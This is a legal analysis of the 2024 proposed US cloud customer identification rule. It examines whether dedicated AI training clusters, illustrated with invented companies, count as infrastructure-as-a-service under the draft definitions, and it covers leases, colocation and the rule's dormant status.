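# Does the 2024 proposed US cloud customer identification rule cover AI clusters built for one customer?

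## The proposed rule and how dedicated AI clusters are put together

On 29 January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, proposed a rule for American companies that rent out computing infrastructure. Those companies would have to find out which of their customers are foreign, verify who they are, and tell the government when one of them trains a large AI model. Many of the largest AI clusters now serve a single AI developer, or lab, under contracts that divide the building, the chips and the daily operations among several firms. Whether the proposed rule would cover a dedicated cluster like this depends largely on whether any firm is renting computers to the lab.

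The proposed rule explicitly includes bare-metal servers (physical machines used by one customer at a time), so it covers a cluster that a lab rents from the owner of the machines, even if nobody else uses it. Of the clusters whose hardware the lab itself controls, some fall outside the rule and others are unclear cases.

The rule never became law, so any reading of it relies on the draft text and the preamble, the Bureau's printed explanation, which guides interpretation but is not part of the rule. Even if a cluster is covered, the provider may have few duties. Under the draft text, which AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) reproduces, a provider first establishes whether a customer and all its beneficial owners (the individuals who control it or hold at least a quarter of it) are U.S. persons. If they are, the rest of the rule does not apply to that account,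 so a covered cluster used by an American lab with American owners could require very little paperwork.

### Rented servers and the problem of the vanishing customer

Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) is the most basic kind of cloud computing. The customer rents processing power, storage or network capacity and installs whatever software it likes, including the operating system, while the provider keeps the machines running. In software as a service, such as webmail, the customer uses a finished program that the provider runs. Platform as a service lies in between, where the provider supplies a ready-made environment and the customer adds its own code.

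Much IaaS is provided as virtual machines. Software divides one physical server into several simulated computers, so separate customers share the hardware. A bare-metal customer instead gets a whole physical server from the provider. In colocation, the customer brings its own servers and rents space, power, cooling and network connections for them. A bare-metal customer and a colocation customer may run the same programs on the same model of server in the same hall, but the provider supplies only the bare-metal customer's server, and that difference matters a good deal for the proposed rule.

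The rule grew out of concern about rentals much smaller than an AI cluster. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) that foreign hackers had used American servers to steal data and intellectual property, to spy and to target critical infrastructure, and could quickly move to replacement servers from other American providers. To open an account, an attacker normally needed only an email address and a means of payment, as providers had no common standard beyond that. The attacker then routes traffic through the rented machine to hide its origin. Kelly and Saade's *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products* includes virtual private servers, a cheap form of virtual machine, among the tools that hackers set up rapidly for this purpose to evade government surveillance. The Department of Commerce's first request for public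 comment, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), describes how attackers then destroy the evidence and start again with another service.

The provider may then have hardly anything to give investigators with a legal demand. Investigators may find even less if the account was opened by a foreign reseller, a foreign company that opens an account to supply computing to others, because the reseller may never have recorded who its customers were.

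Renting a dedicated AI cluster is very different from opening a short-term account with a throwaway email address. The provider usually spends months negotiating with the customer and knows who it is. A front company could still sign the contract, and in that case the check on beneficial owners would be useful. The Bureau had a newer concern about large clusters, which was that foreign actors could rent them to train models that assist or automate hacking. For dedicated clusters, the report on model training is the part of the rule most likely to give the government information that the provider's files do not already contain, but the legal basis for that part no longer exists.

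### From the 2021 order to the 2024 proposal

The legal authority for the proposed rule goes back to a national emergency that President Obama declared in April 2015, in Executive Order 13694, over malicious cyber activity from abroad. The declaration allowed him to use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 statute that lets a president restrict dealings with foreign persons during a declared emergency. President Trump relied on the same statute and emergency when he issued Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, as he reported to Congress in the White House's *Text of a Letter to the Speaker of the House of Representatives* (2021).

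Section 1 of Order 13984 directed the Commerce Secretary to propose regulations requiring American IaaS providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and keep records about them. The Secretary could exempt providers, types of account or types of customer that followed good security practice. Section 2 allowed the Secretary, after an investigation and a finding of abuse, to take what the order calls special measures, which meant prohibiting or putting conditions on accounts held by particular foreign persons or by persons in particular foreign jurisdictions. The Bureau carried Section 5's definition of an IaaS product over into the 2024 proposal. Most of the cluster question therefore depends on wording from an order that was about hackers and rented servers and did not mention AI training.

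Commerce published its request for comment on 24 September 2021, before drafting a rule. Among other things, it asked whether providers knew who was using their products through resellers, and whether they could check only foreign customers or would in practice have to check everyone. Many of the 21 comments favored a broad definition of "provider", to catch as much hacking as possible, while others wanted a narrow one that would exempt companies selling only platforms or finished software. Several opposed covering the foreign subsidiaries of American companies, an objection the Bureau later accepted.

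The draft came more than two years later, after President Biden had expanded the task. Section 4.2(c) of his Executive Order 14110 on AI safety, issued on 30 October 2023, directed Commerce to require reports from IaaS providers whenever a foreign person used their services to train a large AI model with potential for malicious cyber use. Section 4.2(d) added that providers must ensure their foreign resellers verify customers too. In the White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023), Biden presented the order to Congress as a further step in the 2015 cyber emergency. That explains why the proposed rule's reporting duty always refers to models with capabilities "that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity", and never simply to large AI models.

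The January 2024 proposal combined the two orders. It would require a U.S. IaaS provider to run a written customer identification program, with procedures for telling foreign customers from American ones and verifying the identities of the foreign ones. The provider would also have to make sure that its foreign resellers ran such programs, and report to Commerce when it knew of a transaction with a foreign person that could allow that person to train a large model of the kind just described. The proposal would also let the Secretary use the special measures of Order 13984 case by case.

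In its public announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security compared these requirements to the "know your customer" checks that other industries already carry out. The comment period closed on 29 April 2024 (Akin, *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, 2024). In its comment, i2Coalition (2024), an internet infrastructure trade group, complained that the IaaS definition was vague enough to include almost any online service that lets users enter information. That objection concerns the small end of the market. It does not settle whether the definition covers a cluster worth billions of dollars, because the definition could be too broad for small services and still leave out large clusters.

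### Where the rule stands in December 2026

As of December 2026, no final rule or notice of withdrawal has been found. The proposal's progress is well documented up to early 2025, but there is little information after that.

Federal agencies list their pending regulations in the Unified Agenda, which gives each one an identifier number. The proposed rule is listed under 0694-AJ35 and the 2021 request for comment under 0605-AA61, so finding the full history requires searching for both numbers. In the fall 2024 edition, the rule was at the final rule stage, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024), which means that Commerce planned to take final action next. After the administration changed, Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) did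 not include the rule in its highlights of the spring 2025 edition, which covered rules at the proposed, final and completed stages.

A rule can leave those lists without being withdrawn. According to the Regulatory Information Service Center's *Introduction to the Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions-2026* (2026), agencies move items to a separate long-term list if they expect no action on them within twelve months. They record withdrawals among the completed actions. A move to the long-term list would fit the 2025 evidence.

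The next edition of the agenda does not clearly confirm this. The Department of Commerce's *2026 Unified Agenda of Regulations* (2026) announced that edition on 14 August 2026, and it covers November 2025 to October 2026. A law firm's summary, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, goes through the short-term, long-term, completed and withdrawn items and does not list the customer identification rule under any of them. The firm was summarising rules that affect international trade and may have passed over this one, but it did include a long-term rule on data center transactions, so the omission is still some evidence. FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a page in a third-party database that matches proposals to later final rules, shows no match for this proposal, which is weak evidence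 in the same direction.

The proposed rule is probably best described as dormant. Commerce could still revive it, since the agenda does not confine agencies to the regulations listed there, but Executive Order 14192 of January 2025 would make that harder by requiring agencies to identify at least ten existing regulations for elimination for each new one. Industry does not seem to have treated the proposal as an active threat in 2025 either. When the White House budget office asked that spring which regulations to cut, the Information Technology Industry Council's *Response to OMB Request for Information on Deregulation* (2025) listed many, including several that were still only proposals, but did not mention this rule.

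The customer identification rule could be confused with another proposed cloud computing rule, which the fall 2024 and spring 2025 agendas list under Commerce's program on the information and communications technology supply chain. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), that program's regulations deal with technology from suppliers under the control or jurisdiction of a foreign adversary. The customer identification rule concerns the customers who rent technology from Americans, not the suppliers who sell it to them.

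The proposal's legal basis has changed more than its formal status. President Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, but Order 13984, which he issued himself, is still in force. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026) lists the orders issued under the 2015 emergency and marks only Order 14110 as revoked. Trump issued this notice on 24 March 2026 to extend the emergency for another year.

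Customer identification and the special measures keep their legal basis in sections 1 and 2 of Order 13984, respectively. The duty to report large training runs came only from section 4.2(c) of Order 14110, the sole authority the preamble cites for it, and that order is no longer in force. Commerce might try to base the duty directly on the emergency statute, but the statute gives its powers to the president, and Order 14110 had delegated this one to the Secretary. A new order could restore that delegation.

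The Commerce Department could still argue for keeping the duty on foreign resellers. The explicit instruction to bind them was in section 4.2(d) of Order 14110, which is also no longer in force. However, Order 13984 already required procedures for verifying any foreign person acting as a "lessee or sub-lessee" of IaaS products, and a reseller's customer looks very much like a sub-lessee.

The section numbers would probably change as well. The draft would have added sections 7.300 to 7.310 to title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, but in July 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Redesignation of Regulations for Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services* (2024) moved the existing part 7 to part 791. The original numbers are still correct for citing the proposal.

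### The four layers of a dedicated cluster

In the usual picture of cloud computing, one company owns the data center, fills it with servers, maintains them and rents them out. The proposed definitions fit this arrangement well. A dedicated cluster is often put together differently, because its four layers require different kinds of funding and skill, and a separate company can hold each one. The companies in the table are invented.

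| Layer | What belongs to it | Who holds it in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Land, building, power supply, cooling | Dunmore Estates |
| Hardware | AI chips, the servers that house them, the network between them | Tessel Compute |
| Operation | Repairs, monitoring, firmware updates, control of who enters | Hollis Services |
| Software | Operating system, training code, the AI models | Larkspur, the lab |

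Dunmore has a site with a large grid connection and builds a data hall there. Tessel borrows money, buys assembled servers containing 50,000 AI chips and installs them in the hall, paying Dunmore for space and power. This arrangement is called colocation, and Tessel is the customer. Tessel has no technicians, so it pays Hollis to keep the machines working. Larkspur then signs a five-year contract with Tessel for the entire capacity. Larkspur's engineers log in from another city, load their own operating system and start training. Larkspur has no contract with Dunmore or Hollis, and its engineers may never meet anyone from either company.

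On these facts, the proposed rule would clearly apply to Tessel's service to Larkspur. Tessel offers processing power, Larkspur runs software of its choice on it, and the two have a recorded business relationship. Dunmore sells space and electricity, and Hollis sells labor. Neither the number of machines nor the absence of other tenants makes a difference.

Now suppose that Larkspur buys the 50,000 chips itself and Tessel drops out. The hall, Hollis's technicians and the training runs stay the same, but Larkspur is now Dunmore's colocation customer and Hollis's client, and it is hard to identify anyone who is renting it a computer. If Larkspur were a foreign lab, Tessel would have had to verify it as a foreign customer under the first arrangement. Under the second, Dunmore and Hollis could each argue, with some justification, that they provide no computing.

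Many real arrangements could fall between these two. A finance company might buy the chips and lease them to Larkspur, which would possess the machines without owning them. Dunmore might take over repairs and charge a single price for space and service. Or Hollis might run the software that assigns machines to jobs as well as making repairs, so that Larkspur's engineers would use a working computing service on hardware their own employer owns.

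In the preamble, the Bureau explains that the definition covers offerings where the customer does not "manage or control the underlying hardware" and contracts with a third party for access to it. Larkspur fits that description as Tessel's tenant. Larkspur as owner is harder to classify, because it has full legal control of the chips but Hollis does nearly all of the managing.

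## Bare-metal and single-tenant servers in the definition of an IaaS product

Larkspur rents the simplest kind of dedicated cluster from Tessel, which owns all the machines. Whether the proposed rule would apply to the cluster depends on the definition of an IaaS product in section 7.301. The other key terms use that definition, since a provider is a company that offers an IaaS product and an Account is a recorded business relationship for supplying one. If the cluster is not an IaaS product, Tessel would have no duties for it under the rule.

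In the Bureau of Industry and Security's definition, an IaaS product can be a service as well as a product. It must be "offered to a consumer" and must supply a basic computing resource, such as processing power, storage or a network. The consumer must be able to install and run "software that is not predefined", including operating systems and applications. Free products and trials count. Under the definition, the consumer "typically does not manage or control most of the underlying hardware", but does control the operating systems, storage and any applications it installs.

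Under the rest of the definition, the term includes managed products, where the provider handles some configuration or maintenance, and unmanaged ones, where the provider only has to keep the product available. It also includes virtualized products, which are virtual machines that people reach over the internet, and dedicated products, where one person gets the whole machine.

Only the opening test sets conditions that a product must meet. The sentence on control describes what is "typically" the case, and the term is "inclusive of" the listed kinds of product, not limited to them. A product could therefore be an IaaS product without exactly fitting any of those kinds. Renting someone a whole machine is probably not enough if that person cannot run their own software on it.

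Tessel's cluster clearly meets most of the definition. It provides processing, storage and networks, any one of which would be enough, and Larkspur installs its own operating system and training code. Only the cluster's size and the word "offered" leave room for serious argument.

### From one server to 100,000

The dedicated clause covers products that give the "total computing resources of a physical machine" to "a single person", and its example is bare-metal servers. In the draft, a person can be an individual or an entity, such as a corporation, partnership or joint venture. Larkspur is therefore a single person however many researchers it employs. *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, paraphrases the clause as covering machines provided to "an individual person". This could mislead, because the clause does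 not use the word "individual", which in the draft always means a human being.

Suppose that Tessel rents Larkspur one bare-metal server. The clause describes exactly this arrangement, and it applies in the same way if Tessel rents Larkspur a hundred thousand dedicated servers on the same terms. It also applies if the cluster is counted as one machine. Tessel might argue that the cluster is in effect a single enormous computer, because the network lets all the servers work on one training run, but that computer would still be a physical machine whose resources all go to a single person. The network does not take the cluster outside the definition either, because networks are on the list of resources.

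The definition sets no maximum size and no minimum number of customers. Elsewhere in the draft, a provider's size affects how elaborate its customer identification program has to be, but not whether it needs one. When certifying their programs, providers would report "the number of IaaS customers" on a form that sets no minimum, so Tessel could enter 1.

There is some evidence that the drafters were not thinking of companies like Tessel, which signs one contract in five years. To estimate the cost of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security assumed that each affected firm would open between 100 and 1,000 new accounts a year that were subject to it. The Bureau seems to have had in mind an ordinary cloud company with a steady flow of sign-ups. But these are planning figures, and no provision of the rule depends on them.

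The preamble also contains evidence on the other side, where the Bureau listed "the emergence of large-scale computing infrastructure" among its reasons for the rule. It would be strange to cite large clusters as a reason and then exclude them because of their size. This argument would be somewhat weaker if Commerce revived only the customer checks, since the concern about large-scale infrastructure belongs to the AI half of the proposal. The dedicated clause would remain, because the Bureau took it from the 2021 order on hacking.

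The phrase "accessible over the internet" appears only in the description of virtualized products. Labs may well reach a dedicated cluster through a private line, but coverage under the dedicated clause doesn't depend on how the customer connects.

The other is the word "total". A provider might keep a small processor on each server for its own management software, so the lab would get nearly all, but not all, of the machine's computing resources. This is unlikely to help the provider, because the dedicated clause is not a requirement and a server that narrowly misses it still meets the opening test.

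### Whether a negotiated contract is an offer

Tessel could argue that it never "offered" a product to anyone and simply made a deal with Larkspur. An ordinary cloud company publishes a price list, and anyone with a credit card can sign up. Tessel's whole hall has no published price, and the cluster may not exist yet when the parties sign the contract.

This is probably the best argument for excluding dedicated clusters, but it works only if "offered" means offered to the market in general. The phrase is "offered to a consumer", in the singular, and doesn't mention the public or standard terms. In contract law, a proposal made to one company is still an offer. The draft also refers to resellers who "offer" products "to a third party", again in the singular.

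The examples in section 7.308, on reporting AI training, support the same reading. In one, a foreign company proposes to train a model on a U.S. IaaS provider's computing infrastructure and signs an agreement with the provider. In another, an American company invests in a foreign one, partly in credits for using the American company's computers. The Bureau of Industry and Security treats both as transactions that the reporting duty covers, though neither looks much like a purchase from a price list. The second also resembles the way some AI developers get their computing, in exchange for shares instead of cash. Free and trial products already count, so an unusual form of payment should not matter.

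The examples do not settle, however, whether one negotiated deal is enough to make a company an IaaS provider. The first example assumes that the American company already is one. If Tessel existed only to own this cluster and would never have another customer, it could accept everything in the example and still deny that it offers IaaS products. Whether it does would then depend on the words "offered to a consumer" alone.

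Those words are probably enough. Otherwise, a large cloud company would have to check Larkspur's identity but Tessel, under an identical contract, would not, and any provider could avoid the rule by putting each cluster in its own company. This argument rests on consequences rather than on the text. The text clearly covers a negotiated deal by an established provider. It does not expressly settle whether a company with a single deal is covered, but the much better reading is that it is.

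### "Consumer", "customer" and "product"

Tessel could also point out that Larkspur, a company that rents 50,000 chips, is not a consumer in the everyday sense of someone who buys things for personal use. The draft defines "customer" as an individual or entity that contracts with an IaaS provider for an account, but it does not define "consumer". Lawyers often assume that drafters who use two different words mean two different things.

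The rest of the rule makes little sense on that reading. If only private individuals could be consumers, a product aimed at businesses would not be an IaaS product. Yet the draft requires providers to collect a business customer's trading names, its principal place of business and the jurisdiction whose laws govern it, and to follow an elaborate procedure for finding the beneficial owners of companies. These requirements would apply only to companies that happened to buy a product meant for individuals.

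Using two words also avoids a circular definition. A customer is someone who contracts with an IaaS provider, and a U.S. IaaS provider is someone who offers an IaaS product, so the definition of an IaaS product could not use "customer" without being circular. Probably nobody planned this. The Bureau adopted the product definition from the 2021 order and added its own definition of "customer" in 2024, without making the two match.

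The customer signs the contract, and the consumer runs software on the machines. If Larkspur's parent company signed and Larkspur's engineers did the training, the parent would be the customer and Larkspur the consumer. The cluster would be an IaaS product whether Larkspur or its parent signed.

A third objection is that a whole campus is not a "product", but the definition covers "a product or service", and renting out computing capacity is a service regardless of how much construction came first. Tessel's cluster fills a hall with its own grid connection and cooling plant, all designed around one tenant, so it looks more like a construction project than something a company sells. However, the hall doesn't have to be part of the product, just as a data center isn't part of the rental when someone rents a small virtual machine in it.

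The proposed rule's definition of a U.S. IaaS product fits a large cluster fairly well, because it refers to a product "owned by" a U.S. person or "operated within" the country, and both terms can describe a cluster. The argument against coverage is much stronger if the contract is to build a cluster and hand it over to the lab, because the lab is then buying equipment and may not be renting anything.

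### What the drafters kept from the NIST definition

The Bureau credits its definition to the 2021 order, but much of the wording clearly comes from an older guide to cloud terms. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), another part of the Commerce Department, published this short guide, which became a common reference. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011) described IaaS as the ability to obtain "processing, storage, networks, and other fundamental computing resources" on which the consumer can run "arbitrary software". The Bureau's changes to that wording mostly make it easier to include a dedicated cluster.

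| Point | NIST definition (2011) | Proposed rule (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Processing, storage, networks "and" others | Processing, storage, networks "or" others |
| Software | "Arbitrary" software | Software that is "not predefined" |
| Control of equipment | The consumer does not control the underlying infrastructure, except possibly some network components | The consumer "typically" does not control "most of" the hardware |
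| Getting access | Self-service, without dealing with the provider's staff | Any product or service "offered to a consumer" |
| Sharing | The provider pools its resources among several consumers | Virtualized and dedicated machines both count |
| Use by one organization | A "private cloud", which the organization may own and run itself | Not mentioned |

Tessel's cluster lacks most of the five characteristics that NIST lists as essential to cloud computing. Larkspur cannot get more servers by itself through a website, which NIST calls on-demand self-service. It cannot expand and shrink its capacity quickly, because the hall holds a fixed number of chips. It does not share a pool of machines with other customers. If it pays a flat fee for the whole cluster, its use may not be metered. The cluster clearly has only the fifth characteristic, access over a network. Tessel could find an expert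 to testify sincerely that the cluster is not cloud computing by the government's own standard.

The testimony would not help much, because the proposed rule does not require a product to be cloud computing. The drafters took NIST's description of one type of service and left out its five characteristics of cloud computing. The definition also expressly includes bare-metal servers provided to a single customer, so an argument that IaaS implies shared resources contradicts the text.

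Even NIST's own scheme can include a cluster with one tenant. Mell and Grance describe a private cloud as infrastructure for the exclusive use of "a single organization comprising multiple consumers", such as business units. On this view, Larkspur's research teams could be the consumers who share the pool. This also supports the broad reading of "consumer" in the proposed rule, since the rule's wording comes from NIST, where the term covers parts of organizations and is not limited to private individuals.

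The missing private cloud language matters more for clusters that a lab runs for itself. According to Mell and Grance, an organization can own and operate its private cloud on its own premises. If the drafters had kept this, a lab running its own machines for its own staff might have been using an IaaS product. Under the proposed wording, someone has to offer the product to someone else, so it is much harder to show that the rule covers a cluster the lab controls. The drafters may not have had AI labs in mind when they made this choice, since private clouds had little to do with the hacking that prompted the 2021 order.

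### How much of the hardware the lab can control

Under NIST's definition, the consumer controls its software and perhaps a firewall, and the provider controls everything underneath. Bare-metal customers usually have more control, and may be able to change low-level settings or install software that manages the machine directly. A lab that rents a whole cluster has more bargaining power, and could specify the chips, help design the network and insist on approving who enters the data hall.

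None of this takes the cluster outside the definition, because the definition is qualified by "typically" and "most of". The Bureau of Industry and Security's preamble is less carefully worded, but it does not change this result. Its sentence about consumers who do not manage or control the hardware omits "typically", so a lab with a lot of influence over its rented cluster might seem to fall outside. But that sentence only "includes all service offerings" of one kind, which does not exclude other kinds, and the preamble could not override the word "typically" in the definition.

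The provider's level of service does not matter either, because the definition includes both managed and unmanaged products. The cluster would be managed if Tessel replaced failed chips, updated the firmware and kept the network running, and unmanaged if Tessel only kept the machines switched on and reachable. This part of the definition is about a provider who looks after its own product, so it does not settle how the rule treats an outside company that looks after machines the lab owns.

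### Where infrastructure ends and software services begin

Most of the public argument over the definition concerned "software that is not predefined". Larkspur easily meets this condition when it installs its own operating system. The case is harder when Tessel keeps control of the operating system and provides a scheduling program to which Larkspur's engineers submit training jobs. The engineers still write the training code, but the arrangement resembles platform as a service. According to Mell and Grance, platform customers control the applications they deploy, but not the operating systems or storage.

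The draft definition does not mention platforms or finished software. BSA (2024), a software industry group, read it as excluding both because their users work with whatever platform or program the provider has set up. This seems right for finished software but is less obvious for platforms, because the opening test includes "applications", and a platform customer's own application is software that the provider did not define. The sentence on control supports BSA's reading, since it says the consumer controls the operating systems, which platform customers do not. It is unclear whether "typically" softens that part of the sentence too.

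The proposed rule seems better read as covering Larkspur's scheduled cluster. Larkspur still runs training code of its own choosing on whole machines, and a managed product is one where the provider handles some of the system configuration. Even an express exclusion for platforms might not change the result. BSA's proposed wording would exclude platform services "provided primarily for the purpose of utilizing" the provider's integrated software and tools, but Larkspur is paying for 50,000 chips and uses the scheduler only to reach them.

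A service where customers send questions to a model that Tessel has already installed would be a software service rather than infrastructure, because those customers would be using a predefined program. This would be true even if they kept every chip in the hall busy. The number of chips a customer uses does not affect whether a service meets the definition.

### The preamble's broad reading

The Bureau of Industry and Security made the definition's limits less clear by naming services that do not seem to meet its own test. The Bureau explains in the preamble that the definition would cover content delivery networks, which keep copies of web content close to its readers; proxy services, which pass on internet traffic for their users; and domain name resolution, which translates web addresses into the numerical addresses that computers use. The definition would not cover domain name registration,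 where someone reserves an address, because the registrar provides no processing, storage or other computing resource.

The Consumer Technology Association (2024) objected that customers of the included services cannot install their own software or control an operating system, so the definition would seem to exclude those services. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (i2Coalition, 2024) made a similar objection in more detail. A content delivery customer chooses which files the network stores, but any applications among those files are for other people to use. The group argued that if storing and sending a customer's code made a service IaaS, every email, messaging and cloud storage service would qualify. The group asked Commerce to define "software" and "predefined".

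The Internet Infrastructure Coalition also doubted that the exception for domain registration would work, because registrars often provide name resolution as part of registering a name and the rule might still cover them as resellers. It also worried that virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt a user's traffic, could count as proxy services, although their users can change little beyond settings such as the server's location. That worry had some basis, because a question in the 2021 request for comment, in the same Bureau of Industry and Security docket, had already listed VPN products among the types of U.S. IaaS product.

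These objections are persuasive as readings of the text. The trouble seems to come from the preamble's sentence about "all service offerings" where someone else controls the hardware. That sentence omits the condition about software, so read literally it would cover webmail. A court that had to choose between the regulation and the preamble should follow the regulation, but a provider deciding how cautious to be could not count on that.

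Law firms noticed the same tension. Wilson Sonsini thought the definition looked relatively narrow and would exclude cloud business software. It added that the preamble's examples carry out predefined tasks, so Commerce might believe the rule reached further. The firm expected the rule to apply to the best-known cloud companies and "certain data center operators", among others, and advised companies selling large-scale computing for AI to consider commenting. Morrison Foerster called the definition "intentionally expansive" and thought it could cover many storage and platform services if customers can run their own software on them. Slack, Duffy and colleagues noted in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that Commerce was asking which product categories belonged in the definition.

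Estimates of how many companies the rule would affect varied widely because the definition's outer boundary was unclear. The Bureau of Industry and Security put the number between 25 and 1,837. The low figure was a core group of providers, and the high figure added every American telecommunications reseller, most of which the Bureau did not expect to be affected. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition replied that the definition better matched a census category covering hosting and data processing, which has more than 17,000 entities. The Consumer Choice Center (2024), an advocacy group, thought the definition covered essentially any cloud service.

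A dedicated cluster falls clearly within the definition, despite the dispute over its boundary. Tessel's contract with Larkspur would still qualify under the narrowest plausible reading, which rejects all of the Bureau's examples and limits IaaS to rented machines on which the customer installs its own operating system.

### What the commenters left alone

Only a handful of the industry letters in docket DOC-2021-0007, where Commerce collected responses to the proposal, have been checked. None of them comments on dedicated or private deployments, though others may. The Consumer Technology Association quoted the whole definition, including the dedicated clause, but its argument was about blockchain networks, content delivery, proxies and name resolution. Voci (2024), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, made only one request about the definition, which was to confirm that it excluded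 blockchain networks and the sequencers built on them. In a joint letter with ten other associations, CCIA (2024), which represents computer and communications companies, opposed the identity checks and asked for changes to the AI reporting, but did not dispute the definition of an IaaS product.

The 2021 consultation had not prompted discussion of the subject either. Its specific question about definitions, in the Bureau of Industry and Security docket, was about the terms "United States person" and "United States Infrastructure as a Service Provider", although commenters could raise others.

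Little can be inferred from the silence. Companies that rent out bare-metal servers may have thought the clause too plain to contest, or may have cared more about the cost of checking thousands of small accounts. But the silence does mean that these letters did not prompt the Bureau to explain how a clause about "a physical machine" applies to a cluster, or whether a company with one customer "offers" anything.

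## Clusters whose hardware the lab owns, leases or installs

The proposed rule clearly applies when Tessel owns and maintains every machine that Larkspur uses. Coverage becomes less certain as Larkspur takes over more of Tessel's role. Larkspur could lease the chips and run them with its own staff, buy the chips and rent space for them, or lease an empty building and install everything itself.

The proposed rule is best read as covering a company that must keep working computers available to the lab, but not a landlord that only houses the machines or a leasing company that only finances them. No single test in the draft settles all of these cases, and the text supports this reading more firmly for landlords than for leasing companies.

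| Arrangement | What meets the definition | What fails or is in doubt | Does the rule cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supplier rents out servers and maintains them | Processing, storage and networks, on which the lab runs its own software | Nothing | Yes; the text settles it |
| A finance company leases chips that the lab runs | The lab runs its own software on machines that another company owns | Whether handing over equipment "provides" processing | Probably not, but arguable |
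| The lab puts its own servers in a colocation hall | Possibly the landlord's network connections | The landlord supplies no processing or storage | No; fairly clear |
| The lab leases an empty building with power | Nothing | The landlord supplies no computing resource at all | No; clear |

### What the lab's control of the hardware proves

The rule may still apply when a lab controls its own hardware. As with bare-metal servers, the word "typically" leaves room for exceptions. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's broad sentence in the preamble, about customers who pay for access to hardware they do not control, that lack of control is enough to bring a service under the rule. The sentence does not exempt services whose customers do control the hardware.

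Control is still evidence of whether another company is providing a computing resource. If Larkspur replaces its own failed chips, updates the firmware and decides who may touch the machines, another company has less left to provide. If Larkspur also owns the machines, no other company is providing processing.

This is why Larkspur's influence over the hardware does not affect whether the rule applies, as long as Tessel owns and maintains the servers. The rule would also cover servers that Tessel owned, installed and ran in Larkspur's building, because the definition has no condition about who owns the building.

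### Chips that the lab leases and runs itself

Suppose Tessel becomes purely a finance company. It buys servers containing 50,000 chips, has them delivered to Larkspur and collects rent for five years. Larkspur's technicians do everything else.

The argument for coverage starts with the clause on dedicated products, which describes giving one person the total computing resources of a physical machine. Leasing a server does that, and Larkspur can install whatever software it likes. The definition covers a "product or service", so it does not obviously matter that Tessel supplies a physical object. Several passages also refer to leasing. The preamble mentions servers "offered for rent or lease", Executive Order 13984 calls for procedures to verify any foreign "lessee or sub-lessee", and the draft would let the Secretary exempt particular types of lessee from the customer checks.

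The references to lessees do not by themselves show that leased servers are covered. Cloud customers rent computers, but not everyone who leases a computer is a cloud customer. The order refers to a lessee "of these products or services", meaning IaaS products, so it applies to Larkspur only if the leased servers are already an IaaS product.

The second half of the preamble's reference to leasing suggests the opposite. There, the Bureau of Industry and Security says customers can use the servers "without having to assume the direct maintenance and operating costs". A cloud customer pays those costs indirectly, through the rent, whereas Larkspur would pay directly for electricity, spare parts and technicians. This is good evidence of what the Bureau had in mind, although it comes from a general description of the industry and not from the definition.

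A similar clue, which probably deserves more weight, is that the definition requires even the provider of an "unmanaged" product to ensure that the product is available to the consumer. Finance companies do not usually promise this, and under a typical finance lease the customer must keep paying even if the equipment breaks down. Commerce could reply that Tessel makes the servers available by delivering them and then not interfering with Larkspur's use of them, and that the list of managed and unmanaged products is not exhaustive. But the two kinds seem meant to cover the whole range of what a provider might do, and it is hard to see where a provider with less responsibility than the unmanaged kind would fit.

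The information that providers would have to collect also suggests that the drafters expected them to stay technically connected to the machines. For a foreign customer, the provider would have to record the internet addresses used to reach or administer the account, with the date and time of each access. Its certification form would have to describe the tools it uses to detect hacking and large training runs, and give the date on which it will "deprovision" any account whose holder remains unverified. As a leasing company, Tessel would see no logins and could deprovision Larkspur only by physically removing the servers. This poor fit makes it less likely that the drafters meant to include such a company, though it doesn't prove that the company is outside the definition.

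The broad reading also gives no clear reason to cover leases but not sales. If supplying a machine for someone else to run counts as providing processing, a shop that sells a laptop would be offering an IaaS product, and nobody reads the definition that way. The most natural way to exclude the laptop is to say that an IaaS provider supplies the use of a computer that it keeps available. A lease that leaves all the upkeep to the customer does not meet that test either.

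The strongest argument for including leases is the purpose of the AI reporting duty. The Bureau wanted to know about the training, and a foreign lab can train the same model on leased chips as on rented servers. The purpose of the customer checks gives less support for including leases. Those checks were a response to hackers who abandon one rented server and quickly move to another, which is hard to do with equipment delivered under a five-year contract.

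Providers could not easily avoid the rule by calling a rental a lease. If Tessel continued to repair the machines, its service would still be a managed product, whatever the contract called it. The draft's definition of "transaction" includes some wording against evasion, but this applies only to arrangements meant to get around the special measures in section 7.307. It does not widen the definition of an IaaS product to cover genuine leases.

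The contract's terms for a failed server are probably the most useful evidence of whether the rule applies. It probably applies if Tessel has to repair or replace the server, or charge less until it works again, because Tessel is then supplying working computers. If Larkspur has to fix the server and still pay the full rent, Tessel is financing equipment and the rule probably does not apply. But this test is not in the draft, and Commerce could adopt the opposite view of leases without contradicting the definition.

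### The chip leases behind xAI's Colossus 2

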